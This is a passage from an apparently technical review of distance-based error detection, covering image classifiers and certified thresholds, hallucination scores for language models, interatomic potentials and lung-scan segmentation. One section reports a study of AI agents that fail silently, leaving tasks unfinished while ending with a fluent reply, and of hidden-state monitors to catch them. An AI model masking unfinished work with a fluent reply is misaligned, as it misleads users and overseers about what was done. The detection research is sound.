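Gogulapati found that distance made the ranking worse, while Shin and Kim found small improvements. Both found that distance alone ranks errors worse than MSP does. On clean images, the residual distance for ViT-B/16 had an AUROC of 74.7%, compared with 87.8% for MSP, a larger gap than on the CIFAR-10 network.

Differences between the fusion rules could explain the rest. CANARY puts both signals on the same scale, chooses the weighting that ranks errors best, and gives distance as little as 5% of the weight. Logistic regression instead fits the probability of an error, and with its weights, distance can change the order of the confident predictions.

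MSP also left less room for improvement on the CIFAR-10 network, where its AUROC was already 92.3%, higher than on any of the ImageNet networks. Among the ImageNet networks, CANARY's gain had almost vanished once MSP's AUROC reached 87.8%. The CIFAR-10 test used only clean images, while CANARY's largest gains came on natural images unlike the training photographs.

An engineer should therefore start with MSP and add a distance score only if it improves the ranking on held-out images. Gogulapati did not test combining the scores by rank, so it is unclear whether a better rule would have made the centroid distance useful or only kept it from worsening the results.

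### Thresholds from normal images and known errors

A fused score only ranks predictions. To decide which ones to accept, the engineer also has to set a threshold.

The simplest rule accepts a fixed share of held-out normal images, such as 95%. This needs no labels and fixes how many normal images go to a person, but not the error rate. In Gogulapati's test, accepting 90% of the images left an error rate of 3.1% with entropy and 5.1% with distance.

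Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, use known errors to set the threshold instead. Each class's prototype is the average softmax output of its correctly classified training images, and the class's threshold is the smallest distance from that prototype to any wrong training prediction. The system accepts only images closer than the threshold, so it rejects every known training error. The score is based on softmax outputs, but the same rule would work with distances between features.

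A single training image can determine this threshold. Suppose the network labels 1,000 training images "ape", most of them within 0.05 of the prototype, and the closest wrong prediction is at 0.30. The threshold is then 0.30, and nearly all apes pass. But if someone has mislabelled one clear photograph of an ape as a bear, the network's correct prediction counts as an error, at a distance of perhaps 0.001. The threshold drops to that distance, and the system rejects almost every ape. Collecting more training images can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the system will catch errors on new images, since the next error may lie closer to the prototype than any known one.

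Sikar and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds, which avoid this sensitivity. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.05 raised the ratio of right to wrong predictions from 64:1 to 632:1 on the handwritten digits that their network had trained on, and rejected about 8% of those images. The 0.05 threshold also rejected 61% of handwritten letters and 97% of CIFAR-10 images converted to the same format as the digits. But some errors lay within 0.05 of a prototype, so the smallest-distance rule would need a threshold below 0.05 for at least one class.

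Another common approach is to label a calibration set and choose the highest coverage at which the observed error rate meets the target. This favours thresholds that happened to let through few errors in that sample. Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this approach in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using 200 calibration examples and a 5% target. The error rate on new data exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

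### Certifying an error rate

A certificate replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound that allows for luck. The calculation is easiest when the network makes no errors on the accepted calibration images. If the true error rate among accepted images were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in m of them would be 0.95^m. Once this chance is small enough, the engineer can rule out an error rate of 5% or more.

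For a single threshold chosen in advance and 95% confidence, the chance must be at most 0.05. This requires 59 images, because 0.95^59 = 0.048. But Gogulapati considered 315 rules, from five scores, 21 thresholds each and three calibration set sizes. With so many attempts, some rule could easily look safe by luck. To keep the total chance of any false certificate below 5%, each rule gets an equal share of it:

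δ = 0.05 / 315 = 0.000159

m ≥ ln(0.000159) / ln(0.95) = 170.6

The system must therefore accept at least 171 calibration images without a mistake. One mistake raises the minimum to 220. The Clopper-Pearson bound gives the highest plausible error rate for any number of accepted images and errors. An engineer who chooses one score and one calibration set size in advance has only 21 rules to test, which lowers the minimum from 171 to 118.

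The table shows the share of test images that each score accepted with a certified error rate of at most 5%:

| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP and entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | None | None | 62.0% |
| All three | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |

With 250 images, the MSP rule accepted 178 without an error, just above the minimum, and its bound was 4.8%. No rule based on distance or the three-signal fusion could be certified. If a score ranks even one error among the most trusted images, a rule based on it must accept 220 of the 250 with no further mistake to be certified. A poor ranking therefore does the most harm when labelled images are scarce.

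The bound is conservative. With 1,000 images, the entropy rule's actual error rate on the test set was 2.05%, less than half the target. Other bounds are even more conservative. Zhou and Wang calculate that, for a 5% target with 200 calibration images and 90% confidence, the Hoeffding bound would require 1,520 accepted images without an error, compared with 149 for Clopper-Pearson.

The calibration labels must not be used to build the score, so an engineer who certifies CANARY needs one labelled set to choose w and compute the shares, and a separate one for the certificate.

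### Why the guarantee lapses under shift

The calculation assumes that calibration images and future images are independent draws from the same population. A certificate limits the average error rate in that population, but the error rate for some groups of images can be much higher. Suppose 90% of accepted images are clear, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are dim, with a 20% error rate. The average is 3.8%, which meets a 5% target. If a camera fault makes half of the accepted images dim, the average rises to 11%, even though the network and threshold haven't changed.

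Zhou and Wang measured this effect on simulated data from six groups that differed in how common errors were and how easy they were to detect. They used Clopper-Pearson bounds at 90% confidence, which allow up to 10% of trials to exceed the target. When calibration and test data came from all six groups, at most 1% of trials exceeded it. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, 11%, 27% and 30% of trials exceeded targets of 5%, 10% and 20%, respectively.

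They found the same pattern with a detector of AI-generated images. At a threshold certified for a 20% target, the share of fakes among accepted images was at most 2% for two image generators but 23% to 30% for two others. When the calibration data left out some generators, the error rate never exceeded the target if the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators, and always did if it contained all three.

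Certifying a threshold for each known group and using the strictest one reduced the failures. In the simulation with a 10% target, failures fell from 27% of trials to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. This approach still gives no guarantee for a new group.

CANARY ranks errors slightly better than MSP on shifted images, but even with a better distance score fused in, a certificate from clean images does not limit the error rate on shifted ones. To restore the guarantee, the engineer has to label images from the new conditions and calibrate again.

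## Using hidden-state geometry to flag wrong answers from language models

Every method so far relies on a fixed list of classes, which a language model lacks when it answers a question in free text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one it computes probabilities over its whole vocabulary. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that scores designed for class probabilities do not carry over directly, because the possible answers are practically unlimited and a score has to cover a whole series of distributions.

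The closest equivalent of maximum softmax probability (MSP) is sequence probability, the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Long answers score lower just because they are long, and when a correct answer can be worded in many ways, its probability is split among the wordings. Researchers use such scores to look for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the text supplied with the question.

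The model also computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Researchers compute distance and spread from these vectors.

### What takes the place of a class prototype

Without classes, an answer's features need something else to compare them with:

| Reference | Labels needed | Answers per question | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre of trusted examples | Enough to pick out good answers | One | How unusual the answer looks |
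| One centre for correct answers and one for incorrect answers | Examples of both | One | Which group the answer resembles |
| Other answers to the same question | None | Several, often five or ten | How much the answers differ |

Either kind of centre gives each answer its own score. The spread of several answers gives only one score for the whole question, so it cannot show which of ten conflicting answers is wrong.

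### Distance token by token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, adapted Mahalanobis distance to free text. Earlier attempts averaged the features of all the tokens in an answer and measured how far this average lay from a centre. Averaging first can hide unusual tokens. If hₜ is the feature vector of token t, h̄ is the average over an answer's N tokens, and the centre μ and covariance are fixed, then

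(1/N) Σₜ d²(hₜ, μ) = d²(h̄, μ) + (1/N) Σₜ d²(hₜ, h̄)

The distance of the average keeps only the first term on the right. Suppose an answer has two tokens that lie at 4 and −4 along a feature with a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their average is 0, which looks perfectly typical, although each token is four standard deviations out. (In practice, the older method also fits its centre and covariance to averaged vectors, so the two methods differ by more than this term.)

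The token-level method works as follows:

1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and grade the answers.
2. Keep only the tokens from good answers. On five datasets, the researchers required an exact match with the reference answer. On the others, they required a value above 0.3 from AlignScore, a separate model that estimates how well one text supports another.
3. At each layer, compute the mean and covariance of these tokens' features.
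4. For a new answer, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of every token at each layer and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.

All tokens share one centre per layer, whatever word they represent. For relative Mahalanobis distance, the researchers fit the second Gaussian to the model's answers on a background dataset.

The best layer varies from task to task, so a supervised step combines distances from different layers. The researchers split the training questions into two parts and use the first to fit the centres and covariances. On the second part, they compute the layer distances, reduce them to ten principal components and fit a linear regression that predicts the quality of each answer. They reduce the distances because those at neighbouring layers are highly correlated, which makes a regression overfit. They split the questions because distances are too small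 when measured on the same tokens used to fit the centres. Finally, the researchers refit the centres and covariances on all the training questions. The regression can also take the sequence probability as an input.

### Results against sequence probability

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured success with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It is the improvement in average quality that a score achieves over random rejection, as a share of what a perfect ranking would achieve. When answers are simply right or wrong,

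PRR = (AURC of random − AURC of score) / (AURC of random − AURC of perfect)

For the earlier table of ten ranked predictions, the PRR is (0.2 − 0.0946)/(0.2 − 0.0311) = 0.62. A random ranking has a PRR of 0, and a ranking worse than random has a negative PRR.

The next table shows the PRR for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. SAPLMA is an earlier method that trains a small neural network on the hidden states to predict whether an answer is true.

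| Task | Sequence probability | SAPLMA | Supervised relative distance | Distance with sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
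| MedQUAD (long medical answers) | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

Across all eleven datasets, some graded in two ways, the supervised distance alone beat sequence probability in 10 of 16 comparisons. It did well on long answers, mathematics and multiple choice but did worse than sequence probability on TriviaQA, SciQ, CoQA and TruthfulQA. With sequence probability as an extra input, it beat sequence probability alone in 12 of the 16. The gain on MMLU is striking because neither signal scored much above 0.5 alone.

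The choice of tokens mattered a lot. Before the supervised step, keeping only good answers in the reference set raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. Middle layers usually worked best. Distances computed from averaged features mostly had a PRR near or below zero. They were somewhat informative on GSM8k, but did not beat sequence probability there either.

The researchers also scored individual claims within longer texts generated by Mistral 7B. On this task, the supervised distance had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for claim-conditioned probability (CCP), an output-based score that depends on whether the model's alternative tokens would change the claim's meaning. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC to 0.750.

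Scoring an answer adds 5% to 8% to the time the model takes to write it, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that sample several answers. On most datasets, a few hundred graded answers worked almost as well as several thousand, but they need to come from the task being scored. When the researchers trained the regression on other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, the PRR of the version with sequence probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below sequence probability alone. A different fusion rule performed better. In seven such tests, its PRR was never more than 0.04 below that of sequence probability, and it was clearly higher on SciQ and MMLU.

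### One centre for correct answers and one for incorrect answers

The regression uses labels to learn how much each layer's distance matters. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels more directly, to place one centre among correct answers and another among incorrect ones. The study covered 11 models from five families, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. Its main dataset was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions come with correct and incorrect answers. The researchers fed these answers to the models instead of having the models write their own, and recorded the features of the last token.

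The researchers first reduced the features to a few dimensions with partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the labels. The best number of dimensions was between two and eight for every model. More dimensions mainly added noise. For the smallest GPT-2, a classifier's AUROC fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32.

They then computed the mean of each group. If an answer lies at Euclidean distance d_c from the correct centre and d_i from the incorrect one, its confidence is

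exp(−d_c) / [exp(−d_c) + exp(−d_i)] = 1 / [1 + exp(d_c − d_i)]

Across nine models, this rule achieved an AUROC within 0.02 of that of a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the same features). Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours also came within 0.02. The two groups therefore differ mainly in the position of their centres, and modelling the shape of each group adds little. Splitting each group into sub-clusters, with two or three centres per group, lowered the AUROC by 1.3 to 2.4 points.

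Estimating a mean also takes few examples. On GPT-2, the rule reached 0.69 with 25 labelled answers and 0.76 with 100. On a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, it scored slightly higher than the probe with 400 labels, 0.907 against 0.894.

### Why the two-centre rule does not measure unfamiliarity

Any distance common to both centres cancels, as it does in the Gaussian model's class probabilities, so an answer can get high confidence even if it is unlike anything in the training set.

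The opposite case is a common misconception, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney." This sentence is ordinary and well formed, and its features may lie close to those of many other false statements. A rule based on distance to trusted text in general could easily accept it. The two-centre rule flags it because people have labelled similar statements as false. In this sense, the line between the centres is a supervised direction for correctness, even though the rule uses distances.

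The experiments support this reading. Label-free features of the hidden states had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62, although CCS, a probe trained without labels, reached 0.85 on one model. The probe's direction also somewhat influences what a model writes. When the researchers shifted the features of Qwen2-7B along this direction while the model answered TruthfulQA questions, its error rate ranged from 52% to 61%, depending on the direction and size of the shift. Shifts in random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

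The two-centre rule's advantage over output confidence depends on the questions. Cho and colleagues compared it with P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the two-centre rule had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.48 for P(True). On three ordinary question sets, the two methods performed similarly, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 for the two-centre rule and 0.93 to 0.95 for P(True). TruthfulQA contains questions that lead models to make confident mistakes, so a confidence score should do badly there.

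### Moving the correctness direction to a new task

A correctness direction learned on one dataset may be of little use on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and FEVER (fact-checking). For the eight models, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. Probes trained on each dataset's own labels did find a usable correctness direction, but these directions differed between datasets. On HaluEval, another hallucination dataset, the TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08.

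Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one worked much better for the larger models. The table omits HaluEval, as do the researchers' averages.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA alone | Trained on several other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.394 | 0.806 |
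| Qwen2, 7 billion | 0.660 | 0.905 |

All the models with at least a billion weights had been trained to follow instructions, and the smaller GPT-2 models had not, so it is unclear whether size or training explains the difference. These figures also may not apply to a working system, because Cho and colleagues did not test the rule on answers that the models wrote freely.

### The spread of several sampled answers

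Without graded answers, an engineer can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. Chen and colleagues introduced a hidden-layer version of this idea, EigenScore, in 2024. It collects one feature vector per answer, computes the covariance matrix of these vectors and takes the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which is the product of its eigenvalues. The determinant is large when the answers spread widely in many directions. If they barely differ in one direction, the corresponding eigenvalue is near zero, so the method adds a small constant to keep the logarithm finite.

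Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, replaced the determinant with an estimate of how many different directions the answers occupy:

1. Sample several answers and take the features of the last token of each, from the middle layer.
2. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A and compute its singular values σᵢ. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, which holds the dot products between the answers.
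3. Divide each singular value by their sum: pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ.
4. Compute the entropy H of these shares. The effective rank is exp(H).

Effective rank is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction, and it equals the number of answers if the vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Lengthening all the vectors by the same factor changes the determinant but not the effective rank.

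For example, suppose three answers have vectors of length 5. If every pair has a cosine of 0.96, the answers probably mean much the same. In a second case, two answers have a cosine of 0.96 and the third is at right angles to both.

| | All three alike | Two alike, one different |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of AᵀA | 73, 1, 1 | 49, 25, 1 |
| Singular values | 8.54, 1, 1 | 7, 5, 1 |
| Shares pᵢ | 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.08 |
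| Entropy H | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Effective rank | 1.85 | 2.46 |

The score correctly ranks the second question as less trustworthy. Wang and colleagues interpret effective rank as the effective number of distinct meanings, but here it is well above the one meaning a reader would count for the first question and the two for the second. Taking square roots gives small differences in wording more weight. Computing the shares from the eigenvalues themselves would give 1.15 and 2.02.

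The researchers tested the method on four question sets and three models with 7 or 13 billion weights, using ten answers per question. They compared it with EigenScore and with semantic entropy, which uses a second language model to group answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
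|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

Effective rank came first among all the methods compared in 8 of 12 tests, but leads of less than one point could easily change with other questions or samples. Unlike semantic entropy, it does not need a second model, so it took an average of 9.5 seconds per question instead of 11.7.

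The comparison also left out plain sequence probability, which needs only one answer. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1, sequence probability had a higher PRR than EigenScore on both TriviaQA (0.687 versus 0.619) and MMLU (0.405 versus 0.196). They sampled five answers instead of ten, which may have put EigenScore at some disadvantage.

Sampling works only if the model's uncertainty makes its answers vary. When Wang and colleagues lowered Mistral's sampling temperature to 0.1, which makes the model choose its most likely tokens almost every time, the average AUROC of their best version fell from 0.777 to 0.677. A wrong answer that the model gives consistently causes the same problem at any temperature, because ten answers of "Sydney" have very little spread. Measuring how the features change from layer to layer within a single answer did not solve this problem, since its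 AUROC was about 0.57.

### Distance and output scores across four kinds of task

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on the same answers. They used two Llama 2 models and a Mistral model, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and four tasks: keeping to the facts in a supplied text (RAGTruth), giving short factual answers, giving long factual answers, and refusing to answer questions about things that do not exist.

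Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each ranked among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. The researchers suggest that hallucinated answers might not look unusual, because they come from the same model as the correct ones.

This is consistent with Vazhentsev and colleagues' better results, because Agnimo and colleagues tested distances to a fitted reference distribution without a regression on graded answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that such distances performed poorly with averaged features. Their results improved when they scored individual tokens, chose good reference answers and learned from grades. An engineer who skips those steps will probably get results closer to those of the 2026 comparison.

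Sequence probability was a strong baseline, and CCP was among the most consistent scores, but neither was reliable everywhere. Rankings of the 46 scores hardly agreed between tasks, even for the same model. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.09 to 0.13 in that comparison. Rankings from different models on the same task agreed more, with τ between 0.30 and 0.71.

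The best score was sometimes one that doesn't measure uncertainty, such as answer length. On RAGTruth with the larger Llama 2 model, the number of tokens in an answer gave an AUROC of 0.75, and the next best score gave 0.69. The hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of answers to 85% among the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, the token count performed close to chance. Any hidden-layer score for long answers therefore needs to be compared with answer length as well as with sequence probability.

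### Answers about images

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of three vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images, to predict whether the answer was correct. Like Cho and colleagues' linear probe, these probes are supervised classifiers, so they show what information the features contain but do not test distance to a centre.

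The researchers compared the probes with output confidence on VQA v2, which contains questions about everyday scenes, and TextVQA, which contains questions about text in images. The table shows AUROC.

| Model | VQA v2, output | VQA v2, probe | TextVQA, output | TextVQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

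The probes did better than output confidence in three of the six comparisons. They helped most with LLaVA-1.5, whose output confidence was only slightly better than guessing. Where output confidence scored 0.85 or more, the probes did worse.

The probes had a much larger lead on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in the picture. They scored between 0.738 and 0.971, while output confidence scored 0.53 to 0.55. However, the paper lists the same three probe values for LLaVA-Bench, a separate set of 90 open-ended questions. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one set of figures needs checking. A large lead on POPE would fit Cho and colleagues' result on TruthfulQA, since the researchers used the version of POPE with deliberately misleading questions.

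### Agents that fail silently

A language model can also work as an agent, which completes a task in several steps by calling tools such as a booking system. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried to detect silent failures, in which the agent leaves the task unfinished, raises no error and ends with a fluent reply. Their main test used 660 runs of a Llama 3.1 agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. Only 64 runs succeeded.

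Fitting the detector requires only successful runs. The researchers record the features just before the agent acts at each step, then compute each feature's mean and standard deviation over these runs. To get a step's distance, they measure how many standard deviations each feature is from its mean and take the root mean square across features. Gogulapati used the same measure on CIFAR-10. A run's score is the largest distance among its steps.

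| Score | AUROC for failed runs |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state distance | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance between text embeddings | 0.551 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.433 |

Counting steps requires no access to the model and did better than most of the alternatives. Its 95% interval, 0.652 to 0.777, overlaps the hidden-state distance's interval of 0.708 to 0.857. Length probably helps the distance score too, because the largest of many distances tends to exceed the largest of a few. After the researchers removed the part of the distance score that transcript length could predict, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.679. The hidden states therefore contain additional information, but less than the unadjusted AUROC suggests.

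Most of these agents failed by giving up, which may be easier to detect than a wrong answer because it puts the agent in a different state from completing a task. In a set that combined two collections, the AUROC was only 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720) for runs with no tool errors. On arithmetic questions, where failure meant a confident wrong answer, the distance score usually beat text embeddings but was mostly less accurate than on customer service tasks.

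Simple rules were much harder to beat at naming the step where a run went wrong. The researchers compared the step with the largest hidden-state distance with a rule that always picks the last step:

| Agent and task | Largest distance | Always the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, airline | 53% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, retail | 12% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, airline | 31% | 67% |

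The rule of always picking the last step succeeds because of how the failures are labeled. When an agent stops trying, no single step makes the goal unreachable, so the researchers label the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end. When they replayed the 596 failures from the main test, only 11.1% had a step that demonstrably ruined the task. In those failures, picking the last step was little better than guessing.

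Even for detecting failed runs, an AUROC of 0.787 means many false alarms when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail and the threshold flags 10% of successful ones, then in 1,000 runs the detector flags about 32 of the 50 failures and 95 successful runs, a precision of 25%. If only 1% of runs fail, precision drops to 6%. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the score to decide which runs a person should review first.

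## Using feature distance when the model predicts a quantity or an outline

A network that predicts a quantity, such as the energy of a molecule, usually returns a single number. It gives no class probabilities, so there is no maximum softmax probability (MSP) to compare a distance score with. The distance score is usually compared with an ensemble instead, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The standard deviation of their predictions is the uncertainty estimate. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one.

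A model without classes has no class prototypes, so engineers compare an input's features with those of its nearest training examples or with a single centre for the whole training set.

A distance also has no physical unit, so a chemist cannot tell from it how large the error might be. Conformal prediction converts the distance into an interval. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) does this with the mean distance to the k nearest training examples. In a simple version, the chemist divides each error on a calibration set by that example's distance and takes roughly the 90th percentile of these ratios. If that is 4, a prediction at distance 0.5 gets an interval of ±2 and one at distance 1.5 gets ±6. The intervals contain about 90% of true values if new examples come from the same population as the calibration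 set. The conversion keeps predictions in the same order, so it cannot help if the distance ranks errors badly.

### An early test in chemistry

Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, trained a network on 1,901 metal complexes to predict the energy difference between two spin states. They tested it on 116 complexes they had chosen to be unlike the training data. The mean error was 1.5 kcal/mol on the training set and 8.6 kcal/mol on the new complexes.

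The score was the distance in the last hidden layer between a complex and its nearest training examples. Accepting only the 30 or so closest complexes cut the mean error to 3 kcal/mol. Using the distance between input descriptors instead never brought the mean error below 5 kcal/mol.

To get an error estimate in kcal/mol, they assumed Gaussian errors with a variance that grows with distance, and fitted the constants on about 20 of the new complexes.

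| Uncertainty | Errors within one standard deviation | Errors beyond two |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer distance | 77% | 8% |
| Ten-network ensemble | 44% | 23% |
| Repeated runs with random units switched off | 37% | 34% |
| Ideal Gaussian | 68% | 5% |

The comparison favours distance because the researchers did not fit the ensemble's standard deviation to errors on the new complexes. All three measures correlated about equally well with the size of the error, so the table mainly shows that the ensemble's error bars were too narrow.

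A second experiment gives better evidence about ranking. The researchers trained a network on 6,614 small organic molecules and tested it on about 127,000 others. At a mean error of 3.5 kcal/mol, they could accept more than 4,200 molecules using the distance score but only 74 using the ensemble. However, 4,200 molecules is about 3% of the test set, and over the whole set the two scores correlated similarly with error.

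### Distance against ensembles in 2026

Interatomic potentials are networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, replacing slow quantum calculations. The largest take thousands of GPU-hours to train, so training an ensemble of them takes a lot of compute.

Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, trained three networks on the same 30,000 structures from different random starting weights. They compared the networks' disagreement with a distance score from one of them, which works as follows:

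1. Group the training atoms of each element into clusters by their features.
2. Assign a new atom to the nearest cluster of its element and compute the Mahalanobis distance with that cluster's own covariance.
3. Divide by the cluster's threshold, which is the median training distance plus three standard deviations (estimated in a way that resists outliers).

If a cluster has a median distance of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, its threshold is 14. An atom at distance 21 scores 1.5, and any score above 1 counts as outside the training data.

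The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the error in the predicted force, on about 28,000 structures from the same source as the training data and 27,000 from another collection.

| Score | Same source | Other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Three-network ensemble | 0.722 | 0.846 |
| Distance, chosen features | 0.376 | 0.539 |
| Distance, chosen features, averaged over nearby atoms | 0.497 | 0.617 |
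| Distance, last hidden layer | 0.184 | 0.468 |

The ensemble ranked errors much better but needed three networks. The distance score increased a simulation's running time by less than 1% to about 6%.

The last hidden layer did badly because the network computes its 65 features from only 17 numbers. The surroundings of an atom with seven neighbours can vary in 3 × 7 − 3 = 18 independent ways, more than 17 numbers can capture, so different arrangements can have identical features. The researchers instead took 7,194 numbers from earlier in the network, rescaled them to length 1 and compressed them to 128, and also kept the logarithms of the original lengths. Without rescaling, the features had slightly higher correlations (0.383 and 0.600) but failed to flag crystals whose atoms had been pulled far apart, because the features shrink towards zero as neighbouring atoms move out of range, and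 zero lies within the region covered by the training data.

The score was most useful on data far from the training set. For a larger GRACE network on the other collection, the mean force error was 0.123 eV/Å for atoms with scores of at most 1 and 8.4 eV/Å for atoms with higher scores. On a benchmark of crystals close to the training data, rejecting the 20% of structures with scores above 1 reduced the mean energy error only slightly, from 17.7 to 16.3 meV per atom.

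A form of ensemble that needs less compute also outperformed distance. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) added 16 to 64 output layers to one frozen network and measured how much the layers' predictions disagreed. On familiar crystals, this disagreement had a rank correlation with error of 0.637 for one of their networks, compared with 0.259 for distance to the nearest neighbours. Distance had the lowest correlation in all four combinations of network and training data. For predictions of how strongly molecules bind to surfaces, distance correlated negatively with error on three of seven datasets, but on only one with a better network and more training data.

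Full ensembles do not always work well either. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) tested four networks on 3.76 million molecules. The networks' disagreement had a rank correlation of only 0.229 with the energy error. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) reports that hidden-layer distances predicted the uncertainty of relaxed energies (the energies after atoms settle into stable positions) better than ensembles did. Features from a less accurate network worked better for this than features from the predicting network itself.

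These studies measure error differently, so their correlations are not directly comparable. Based on the 2026 results, a shallow ensemble is still the better starting point for a single large network, and distance can serve as an additional check for unfamiliar atoms.

### One score for a whole scan

A segmentation network draws an outline by assigning a class to every pixel, or to every voxel of a three-dimensional scan. Its class probabilities give a confidence for each voxel, but a hospital needs one score per scan to decide which outlines a radiologist should check.

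The usual measure of an outline's quality is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. If the network marks 80 voxels, the true region has 120, and 60 voxels are in both, the Dice score is (2 × 60)/(80 + 120) = 0.6.

González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, trained a network on 160 chest scans and computed a score in these steps:

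1. Divide each scan into patches that overlap by half.
2. Take each patch's features from the middle of the network and average neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain.
3. Compute the patch's squared Mahalanobis distance to one centre for all training patches.
4. Copy that distance to every voxel in the patch. Where patches overlap, give more weight to the patch whose centre is nearer.
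5. Average over all voxels.

The researchers tested whether the score could separate 70 scans from two other collections from the network's normal test scans. The score had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.61 for MSP and 0.75 for repeated runs with random units switched off. At a threshold that accepted 95% of training scans, it accepted 4% of the unfamiliar scans, while MSP accepted 84%. Its AUROC fell to 0.83 for detecting normal scans to which the researchers had added artificial defects.

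The score also flagged some unfamiliar scans that the network had outlined well, and missed familiar scans with bad outlines, where the lesions were very small or unlike those in training. Averaging over patches may contribute to the misses. If 49 patches have a distance of 10 and one has a distance of 100, the average is only 11.8 (ignoring overlap between patches). Lysogorskiy and colleagues instead judge a whole crystal by its highest-scoring atom, which catches a local problem but makes the score sensitive to a single outlier.

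### Unfamiliar hospitals and bad outlines

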